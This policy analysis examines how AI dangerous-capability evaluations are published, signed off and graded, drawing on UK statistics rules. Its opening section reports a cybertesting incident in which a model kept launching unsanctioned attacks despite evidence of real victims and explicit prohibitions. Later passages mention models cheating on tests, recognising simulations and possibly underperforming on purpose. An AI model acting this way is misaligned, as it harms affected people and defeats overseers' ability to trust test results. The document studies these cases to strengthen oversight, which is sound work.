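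AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts. At AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation from the moment before the worst attack, after editing the summary of its earlier work. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an AI model's history with such a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test.

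With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an exact 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). In the 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

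The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they differ on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested.

Anthropic and AISI each had an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the newer AI models. AISI had designed the test and acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, according to The Record. Some of the challenges were faulty because their instructions prohibited the intended way of solving them. Publishing side by side let readers compare the two accounts, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two groups discussed their findings as they worked and AISI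 used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic product, to run its 100 scenarios.

The disagreement is more useful, because it shows which evidence is missing. AISI's researchers had the full reasoning of every AI model they studied, but not the details of how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic has those details, but it also has a commercial reason to prefer one explanation. AISI is now sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which should let METR check what Mythos 5 did. To explain why Mythos 5's successors behave better, METR would probably also need Anthropic's training records, or a test that the newer models cannot distinguish from real work.

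## Reporting, releasing and correcting results

AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of the July incident on the same day, but no general rule required either of them to publish anything. British statisticians have much less freedom, because rules determine who decides on a number's release, when it comes out, who sees it early and what happens if it is wrong.

### How official statistics reach the public

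In a government department, that decision belongs to the Head of Profession for Statistics, a senior statistician. Under the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), staff follow this person's direction, not a minister's, on statistical matters. They must not withhold figures because of political or commercial influence, or restrict a release because the figures "make for uncomfortable reading".

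A fixed timetable makes interference easier to see. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Short guide to Code of Practice standard three*, departments list their releases in a 12-month calendar, give the exact date and time four weeks ahead where possible, and normally publish to everyone at 9.30am on a weekday. Only the Head of Profession can agree to move a date, and the department has to explain the change promptly. If a minister had bad figures delayed until after an election, the public could therefore see that the date had moved. Departments also keep ministers' comments out of the statistical release.

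Ministers can still see some figures before publication. Separate legislation governs this "pre-release access" because the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 bars the Code from dealing with it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Release practice policy* allows 24 hours' access for people who must comment publicly straight away or who need a briefing. One *2025 Pre-release access list* includes two Cabinet Office ministers, their private secretaries and two press staff. The UK Health Security Agency's *Official statistics release practice policy* requires the agency to report a serious breach to the Authority and its regulator, and to explain it in writing. A day is long enough to prepare a favourable account of a bad figure. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped giving ministers early sight of its own figures in 2017.

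Each release also needs a plain account of its quality, including uncertainty, bias and how they affect the use of the figures. If the methods are still changing, producers can temporarily label the figures "official statistics in development", but they must already be confident that the figures help people understand the subject.

Britain's migration figures had this label when the ONS first estimated net migration for the year to June 2023 at 672,000. It raised the estimate to 740,000 in May 2024 and to 906,000 that November, as it got more complete data and improved its methods. The November release put the following year's figure at 728,000, which was 8% above the first estimate for the previous year but 20% below the revised one. The revision therefore turned an apparent rise in a politically important figure into a fall, and anyone who had read the label knew that this could happen.

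### The same rules for AI evaluations

Developers usually publish test results when they launch an AI model, which is also when they are trying to sell it. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 had the company's strongest cyber capabilities yet serves as both a warning to security officials and an advertisement to security companies. Officials may receive 200 pages to read when customers are already using the model.

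Announcing the release date of results four weeks ahead would be awkward for a developer, because it would reveal an unannounced product to competitors and investors. The developer could instead promise to publish the results no later than it releases the AI model, in a document separate from the product announcement, and let a named head of evaluation decide what the document includes. If it also published its list of planned tests in advance, outsiders would notice when one was missing. A model that the company uses only internally would need a deadline counted from the end of testing.

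AISI would find the statistical rules easier to adopt. Its parent department, DSIT, already has a release policy for official statistics, updated in May 2026, that covers ministers' early access. That policy does not cover AISI's research, but the UK Statistics Authority runs a scheme for organisations that want to follow the Code's principles voluntarily. The Authority also has separate standards for how public bodies communicate "wider analysis", and a minister who quoted the invented test's 62% in a speech would be expected to meet them.

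The AI Security Institute (AISI) drafts, reviews and approves its reports, including the kind of headline statements it expects to make, before it starts work on the AI model. This makes an awkward result harder to drop, because the report already has a place for it. However, the drafts are internal, so only insiders would know if somebody removed the result.

Equal access is harder to copy from official statistics. AISI aims to report its findings to a developer before the AI model comes out, and a statistics office would never give a company results so early. The early access is justified here because the developer may need to fix something. The institute can still keep a list of everyone who has seen the result, and the developer can agree not to use it in publicity before the institute publishes.

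Most dangerous-capability evaluations would need an "in development" label, because NIST describes consistent practices as only starting to emerge. Some would not qualify even for that label. For example, METR considered none of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, so a statistician could publish them as a warning about the method but probably not as an estimate of the AI model's ability. The label also needs conditions for removing it, or it will become permanent. For the hospital test, the institute could remove the label once a second laboratory had repeated the work and exercises in real hospitals had given a similar success rate.

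Evaluators will have to change published figures fairly often. Raising a model's score after finding better prompts is a revision and doesn't imply a mistake, whereas fixing a miscount by the grading software is a correction. In both cases, the Office for Statistics Regulation expects producers to be clear about the nature and scale of the change. METR explained both when it corrected its time horizons in March 2026. A government institute should also contact every official whose decision relied on the old figure, which it can do only if it has kept a register of how its figures are used.

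Honest revisions can harm the people who make them. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau had cut its job-growth figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. An evaluator who could lose a job for revising a score has a reason not to revise it, so the rules for corrections have to protect evaluators as well as set out the procedure.

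### Who can hold a result back

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that US administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the June executive order. The instruction came amid concern that criminals could use advanced AI models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within government.

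Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its research as far as possible. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. Budd's main examples of useful CAISI work were reports on the weaknesses of Chinese AI models. Those reports may be accurate, but an agency that can choose which results to publish could give a one-sided picture even if every published number is correct. A release calendar would let readers see when an expected result had not been published.

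The centre had still not resumed by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. Two unnamed former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought the connection could bring it more influence and money. Guidance on methods has continued to appear, including the draft on uplift that NIST released on 24 November.

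CAISI also has less written protection from political interference than it once had. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, reported that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, removed a ban on such interference from its scientific integrity policy. The change followed a dispute about census work, and there is no public evidence that anybody has altered an AI test result.

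The best-documented case of an unpublished government report comes from an exercise NIST held in autumn 2024, in which outside specialists attacked several AI systems. WIRED later reported that they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. One participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group's report on these weaknesses never came out. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the evidence for the motive comes from unnamed sources, but the participant's account supports the claim that a finished report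 stayed private.

Less is known about the terms that other evaluators accept. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text, and said this was not true of its other published reports. SecureBio refuses to let developers delete unfavourable findings. AISI does not say, in its general account of how it tests AI models, who makes the final decision to publish or whether a developer can ask for changes. Readers of an AISI report therefore cannot tell whether a missing result was never measured, was too dangerous to publish or was removed at the developer's request.

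### What confidentiality buys

Confidentiality agreements exist mainly because governments want to test AI models before anyone else can use them. By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A developer that expected every finding to become public immediately might refuse access, or offer it only after release, when customers would already be exposed to any serious weakness. Even a cooperative company can decline testing, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

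Early results also contain information that deserves protection, such as product plans and methods for getting past safeguards. AISI gives access only to named staff and uses code names for the companies and the tests. Legal powers cannot easily replace developers' cooperation, because evaluators depend on technical advice from a developer's staff to get the best performance from its AI model.

These arguments justify delaying publication more than withholding results permanently. When Google's Project Zero, a team of computer security researchers, finds a flaw in another company's software, it generally gives the company 90 days to fix it, then publishes the details whether or not the company is ready. A testing agreement could likewise give the developer ten working days to point out factual errors, trade secrets and hazardous details, and set a publication date that the developer cannot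 veto. The evaluator would decide which changes to accept and say publicly what kinds of material it had removed.

Secrecy about the rules themselves is much harder to defend. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see how the government's voluntary testing scheme works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to hand over key documents about the scheme, despite an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them. Defenders cite national security and say that the framework is still changing. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests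 but says there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems to be right, because the government could, without helping attackers, publish who decides, how a developer can object and how many AI models it has tested.

### Ranges, words and trust

A published result can still mislead readers if they interpret its wording differently than intended. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

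British and American intelligence agencies now use scales that tie each term to a range of probabilities.

| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
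| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The two scales define "unlikely" differently, so a report that both governments will read should print the numbers next to the words. The numbers help other readers too. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) gave people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). When the sentences used only words like "very likely", people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

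For the hospital test, the right probability term depends on which errors the analyst counts. If the analyst counts only sampling error, the chance that the true success rate is above 50% is about 97%, which the British scale calls "almost certain". Suppose the analyst also allows for weak elicitation, cheating and the other errors in the institute's table, treats every value in each stated range as equally likely and assumes that the errors are independent. The central estimate then drops from 62% to about 58.5%, and the chance that the true rate is above 50% drops to about 88%, or "highly likely". This calculation is rough because some of the errors overlap, but it shows why a probability term needs a note on which errors it covers. Anthropic's phrase "may cross", which it used for Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons, is on neither scale and could refer to almost any probability.

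Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said in words that the figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

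Those readers were members of the public looking at familiar statistics. A minister who has to defend a restriction against a company's lawyers may react differently, and a reader can trust a number and still misuse it. Reporting disagreement between experts may also do more damage than reporting a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that in earlier experiments quantified error usually had neutral or positive effects, while reports of experts disagreeing often had negative ones. This matters for red-teaming, where experts can disagree as widely as Anthropic's three chemists did. An institute should still report the split and explain what the experts disagreed about, so that it doesn't look like general confusion.

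On the evidence so far, fear of losing trust is a poor reason to report a score such as 62% without stating its uncertainty. NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results omit even error bars, and says that accurate claims about AI systems require honest communication of uncertainty.

### Two results rewritten

"The model does not provide meaningful uplift" is a typical conclusion about biological risk. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift relative to a status quo. The conclusion omits that status quo, the people, the task and the size of effect that would count as "meaningful".

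Active Site's laboratory trial failed to detect uplift but did not rule it out, and a report could easily have claimed that there was none. The result still allows an increase of about 6 percentage points, which would have nearly doubled the completion rate of the group without AI.

The table contains rewritten versions of that conclusion and the invented hospital result. The left-hand column shows what each part adds, and each of the other columns forms a complete statement when read from top to bottom.

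| What it adds | Instead of "does not provide meaningful uplift" | Instead of "the model scored 62%" |
|---|---|---|
| The people or tasks it describes | In an eight-week trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with internet search alone completed the core laboratory tasks, which stand for steps in making a virus. | On intrusion tasks of the kind found in hospital networks, this version of the AI model succeeds in an estimated 62% of single attempts. |
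| The range | The true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from 9 points lower to 6 points higher. | The 95% range is 49.8% to 74.2%, based on 40 tasks with five attempts each. |
| The main unmeasured errors | The trial did not test trained scientists, work on a real dangerous virus or AI models released since August 2025. | The range leaves out weak elicitation, which could make the true rate up to 8 points higher, and cheating, grading errors and leaked tasks, which could make it lower. The tasks may also be easier or harder than real attacks. |
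| The permitted use | This result can inform research on how AI helps novices. It does not show that any current AI model is safe to release. | For six months, or until the developer changes the AI model, officials can use this result to justify identity checks and more testing. It does not justify a restriction under the minister's rule, or predict how many hospitals criminals will attack. |

The new statements are much longer than the old ones, and a minister may read only the first line. For the hospital test, the briefing's first line could be "In development: the AI model breaks into test hospital networks in roughly half to three-quarters of attempts, and we cannot yet say whether it is over the 50% threshold." This avoids decimals and statistical terms but still makes clear that the question is open. The exact range should come directly below.

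## Signing off a result for use in policy

Before that briefing reaches the minister, somebody has to decide that the result is fit to use and sign off on it by name. If the 62% figure later proves wrong, Parliament and the developer will both want to know who approved it and what that person had been told.

### Who signs what

A team or committee can act as commissioner, analyst, assurer or approver, but the Government Analysis Function wants one individual accountable for each role. "The board approved it" is therefore not a full answer. For the hospital test, the signatures could look like this:

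| Role | What the person answers for | Who it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The work follows the agreed plan, and its limitations are written down | The lead analyst in the institute's cyber team |
| Assurer | Somebody independent has confirmed that the work was properly scoped, carried out, verified, validated and documented, and that it handles uncertainty adequately | A statistician from another department, advised by a security tester who did not write the tasks |
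| Approver | The evidence of checking is good enough for this use | The department's director of analysis |
| Commissioner | The result meets the need, and officials will use it only within its limits | The minister |
| Accounting officer | The department has a system that should catch errors | The department's permanent head |

The analyst and the assurer must be different people, and how independent the assurer should be depends on the importance, size and complexity of the work. A close colleague may be enough for one line in a background briefing. A result that could lead to a product being withdrawn needs an assurer who has a different manager from the analyst.

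Other parts of the guidance are looser. The assurer should tell the approver how the checks went, but the analyst may do this instead. Analysts should act on the assurer's recommendations "as appropriate". An approver might therefore never hear about an objection that the analyst thought unimportant. For the hospital test, the assurer should report directly to the approver and list every unresolved objection.

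The approver must review the evidence and be confident that the analysis is good enough, and should challenge the analyst. An obvious question here is why the institute reran only ten tasks with a larger budget, when an increase of half a percentage point would lift the whole range above the threshold. The approver should then record the approval in writing, for example in the minutes of the meeting.

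A commissioner who accepts a result also accepts its limits. A minister who approved a score as evidence for identity checks should not later cite it to justify a ban, because the approval did not cover that use.

The accounting officer does not check the 62% figure, but can ask a senior colleague to run the assurance system and gather information on how well it works. The department may include this information in its annual report, as the energy department does every year. After a serious error, MPs could ask the accounting officer why the system missed it.

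The guidance has no procedure for a minister who wants to go ahead when the approver refuses to sign. Under British rules on public money, an accounting officer who considers a minister's spending proposal poor value can ask for a written direction, and the National Audit Office receives a copy. A similar written instruction would suit AI evaluations, because the minister could still act but nobody could later claim that the analysts had approved the result.

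### Sign-off inside the companies

AI developers have their own procedures, which they designed for deciding whether to train or release an AI model.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff write up their tests in a Capabilities Report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the AI model has reached a threshold. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

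Under the Frontier Safety Framework that Google DeepMind published in September 2025, an AI model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds needs a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable. The company can't release the model generally until one of its internal councils finds the safety case adequate.

Anthropic has changed its procedure more often. Its first policy committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI notes that later versions, up to 2.2, kept this commitment. Under version 2.2, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on each Capability Report. The company now publishes Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of Risk Reports and to approve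 Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Who reviews it | Colleagues, and sometimes outside reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint | Internal councils |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | The chief executive or a delegate | The same councils |
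| Who can object | Staff, under a policy against retaliation, and the Trust, by requesting an outside review | Staff, through an internal channel, and the board | The councils, by withholding approval |

All three companies can probably meet the rule that the analyst and the assurer must be different people. It is less clear whether the reviewers are independent enough. OpenAI's advisory group reviews work that could delay a product, and its members owe their positions to the people who want to sell that product. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a review by Claude, the company's AI model, of the company's own risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes that people miss, but the assessment covered risks from Claude models, and Claude cannot be the accountable individual whom British guidance requires.

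When a developer decides whether to release its own AI model, it is commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver at once. A British department often holds all four roles too, so this alone does not prove the arrangement is bad. But the department also faces the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and freedom of information requests, none of which depends on its permission, whereas most outside review of a developer depends on the developer's permission. Anthropic, for example, gave METR access to Mythos 5.1 but did not submit the model to AISI. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The Trust's new powers make it more likely that an outsider will read a Risk Report, but reading the report does not give the outsider the power to reject it.

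The June 2026 executive order lets US agencies see some AI models early but gives them no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Developers can still choose to hold models back. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced AI models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of an AI model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's pause is voluntary, and the company can end it.

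A department that receives a developer's score should treat the whole company as the analyst, however many people inside the company have signed it off. The company's approval shows that its leaders were satisfied for their own purposes. The department still needs its own assurer and approver, who may have to record that they could not see the transcripts.

### The White House accord

The most prominent US attempt to bring outsiders into company sign-off is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, which correspond roughly to the British roles. The accord had no dates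 until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do, and by when | Nearest British role |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor AI models' capabilities and alignment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Analyst |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Assurer |
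| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | A second, more independent assurer |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Approver |

The last commitment is worded more weakly than the others. The Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by forming a team, signing a contract with an auditor and announcing a plan, before the auditor had checked anything.

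Nobody has to comply with the accord, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, if a company's outside audit reports now go only to the chief executive, sending them directly to a board committee would be an improvement.

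The accord has no equivalent of the commissioner. The auditor works for the company and assesses whether the company's controls work, so no official can specify what decision a test result must support or how much error is acceptable. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran its cyber tests on schedule and fixed the problems it found, but never check whether the 62% score was correct.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm evaluates controls it helped design. In another, an auditor finds nothing wrong within a narrow agreed scope, and customers mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose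 their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that also calls for rules for auditors, comes from someone with a similar interest. It argues that a credible audit market protects the public and stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out, so any proposal to make accreditation compulsory should be examined closely. Even so, anyone can confirm the gap they describe by reading one page.

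In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise. But it calls effective assessment an open problem, because it is so difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. If that is right, auditors would still lack reliable tests even if they met rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest.

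The accord's signatories could start with AEF-1, the existing standard for outside evaluations. A government that planned to rely on the audits could also require that auditors not review controls they designed themselves, and that each report list what the auditor asked to see but did not get.

### Deciding before the checks are finished

Even a well-qualified auditor may finish too late. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026. Active Site's laboratory trial took about eight months from start to publication. Researchers who began such a trial on the day Mythos 5 came out would have reported on a model that was already two versions old.

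This is a good argument against making every decision wait for a trial, but a weaker one against checking, because much of the checking concerns the test rather than the AI model. An institute can validate its 40 tasks, its grading software and the reasons for the 50% threshold months before a new AI model arrives. For repeat runs of the same analysis, the Government Analysis Function tells assurers to concentrate on version control and on the data and settings for each run. The first AI model to take the hospital test would need the long review, and later models would need a much shorter one.

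Even the shorter review needs to check each new run for cheating and for signs that the model recognised a simulation, because a test that worked on an old AI model can fail on a new one. This happened when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and when Astra recognised simulations.

The most useful checks are fairly quick. Reading all 200 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours, or two working days for five people.

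| Time needed | Check | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | Somebody outside the team reruns the grading code, confirms the version of the AI model and recalculates the range | A miscount, the wrong version or a range that ignores clustering |
| Three days | Five people read all the transcripts | Cheating, crashes and false successes |
| A month | The institute reruns some tasks with a larger budget, and hospital security staff rate how typical the tasks are | Weak elicitation and unrepresentative tasks |
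| Several months | A second laboratory repeats the work, hospitals run exercises and researchers run an uplift trial | A score that does not carry over to real criminals and real hospitals |

British and American guidance both allow people to act before all the checks are complete. For urgent analysis, the Government Analysis Function refers analysts to separate guidance on checking data quickly. It still requires someone other than the analyst to check the work, a rule that applies "in all cases" and explicitly to quick work.

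In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve likewise accepts that a bank may urgently need a quantitative model before validation is complete, and expects tighter controls and warnings about the model's limitations in the meantime. Neither document sets a time limit for this early use, so a temporary approval can easily become permanent, because there is little urgency to finish the checks after the decision has been made.

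A provisional sign-off could combine the two approaches and add a deadline. The approver would sign after the three-day checks, for a named decision only, and the approval would lapse after 30 days. The document would list each unfinished check, who is doing it and when it is due. The 30-day limit is a judgement that should allow enough time to complete the month-long checks. The commissioner could renew the approval once, but would have to give written reasons and inform the accounting officer.

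The approval should also limit what the minister can do with it. By default, it would cover only measures that are easy to reverse, such as identity checks for new customers. In an emergency, it could cover a restriction, but only one that ends when the approval does. If the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had depended on a seven-day approval, officials would have had to justify them again within that time to keep them in force.

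An automatic end means that the public could lose a protection it needs because the assurer missed a deadline. A developer that expected this might be slow to answer the assurer's questions. The single renewal is meant to deal with this risk. If the developer caused the delay, the minister could give that as the reason for renewing.

Officials may also be tempted to call every case urgent, so the register of policy-relevant evaluations could show how many approvals were provisional, how many lapsed and how many the department later withdrew. A department that issued 20 provisional approvals a year and completed the checks on only three would have to explain the shortfall to its accounting officer.

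In the hospital example, the institute reports its result on Monday, and the director of analysis gives it provisional approval on Thursday. The minister then orders identity checks. The month-long checks finish on day 28, and the range still extends above and below 50%, so the director replaces the provisional approval with a full one for the same decision.

### The assurance statement

The full approval comes with an assurance statement, which should fit on one page so that the minister will read it. This statement keeps the "in development" label because no second laboratory has repeated the test.

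| Assurance statement | AI model's success at breaking into test hospital networks (in development) |
|---|---|
| Result | 62% of single attempts succeeded, with a 95% range of 49.8% to 74.2% for tasks of this kind. The test had 40 tasks with five attempts at each. |
| Decision it supports | Whether to restrict the AI model to vetted customers. The decision threshold is 50%. |
| Checks done | An independent statistician reran the grading code and recalculated the range. Staff read all 200 transcripts and marked 100 runs by hand. The institute reran ten tasks with a larger budget. Hospital security staff rated how typical the tasks are. |
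| Checks missing | No second laboratory has repeated the test. Nobody has tried the AI model in exercises at real hospitals, measured how much it helps a novice, or compared it with AI models that criminals can already download. Nobody has tested whether it underperformed on purpose. |
| Objection still open | The assurer considers ten tasks too few to measure weak elicitation. If the true rate is even half a point higher for that reason, the whole range would be above the threshold. |
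| Permitted uses | Identity checks for new customers who want the AI model for cyber work, and testing on 40 more tasks. |
| Excluded uses | A restriction under the minister's rule, a claim that the AI model is safe, a forecast of attacks on hospitals, and any statement about a different version. |
| Expiry | Six months after the last test run, or as soon as the developer changes the AI model. Results from the additional tasks will replace this statement. |
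| Signatories | Lead analyst, institute cyber team. Assurer, statistician from another department. Approver, director of analysis. Commissioner, the minister, who accepts the result and the limits above. |

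## How published evaluation reports measure up

The hospital test's assurance statement is an invented example, designed to have an entry for every step. Developers write real system cards to meet a launch date, and customers, researchers and regulators all read them. Until 2025, developers also had no widely used standard for describing a dangerous-capability test.

### What STREAM grades

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming.

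The criteria fall into six groups. Under the first, which covers the threat, developers should explain which danger a test is relevant to and which results would rule a capability in or out, and print an example question with an answer. The second covers how they built and marked the test. If people marked it, developers should report how often the markers agreed, and if an AI model did, whether anybody compared its marks with human ones. The third covers the exact version of the AI model, the safeguards that were on and the elicitation.

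The fourth group covers scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under different conditions. Under the fifth, developers should compare the results with human performance or explain why they have no comparison. Under the last, they should connect their conclusion to the evidence, describe what evidence would have changed it, and predict how AI models will perform in the near future. They should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

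Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so they never all apply to the same test. If an AI model marks the test and there is a human comparison, 23 apply. Of the other five, three apply only to human markers and two apply only to tests without a human comparison.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of details. Supplying the minimum earns a rating of "partially satisfied", and supplying all or most of the longer list as well earns "satisfied". Some details are too dangerous to publish, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's confirmation instead.

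STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests. If it were applied to the hospital example, the institute could copy all 40 tasks from an old training course and still get full marks for describing them openly, but the minister would have results from the wrong tasks. A good grade means the report gives critics enough information to find such a fault.

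The one-page assurance statement would score poorly on STREAM. It has no example task, no description of the grading software and no human comparison, all of which belong in a supporting technical report. But it names an approver, permitted uses and an expiry date, and STREAM has no criteria for these or for later corrections. A government that plans to act on a result needs both the statement and the technical report.

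### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote STREAM, made the first comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. The companies had published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it. These reports were also among the most detailed of the time. Some other developers had published nothing on their main AI models, or too little to compare.

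Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report and 8 were fully satisfied by at least one. But the reporting on any single test was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. These figures overstate how complete the reports are, because a partial pass counts as much as a full one. They also give reporting the number of questions the same weight as reporting the elicitation details, although poor elicitation can do far more to make a dangerous AI model look safe.

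Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic both included.

No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest on the last by publishing a threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole. They ask for an indicative list, published in advance, that the developer can revise.

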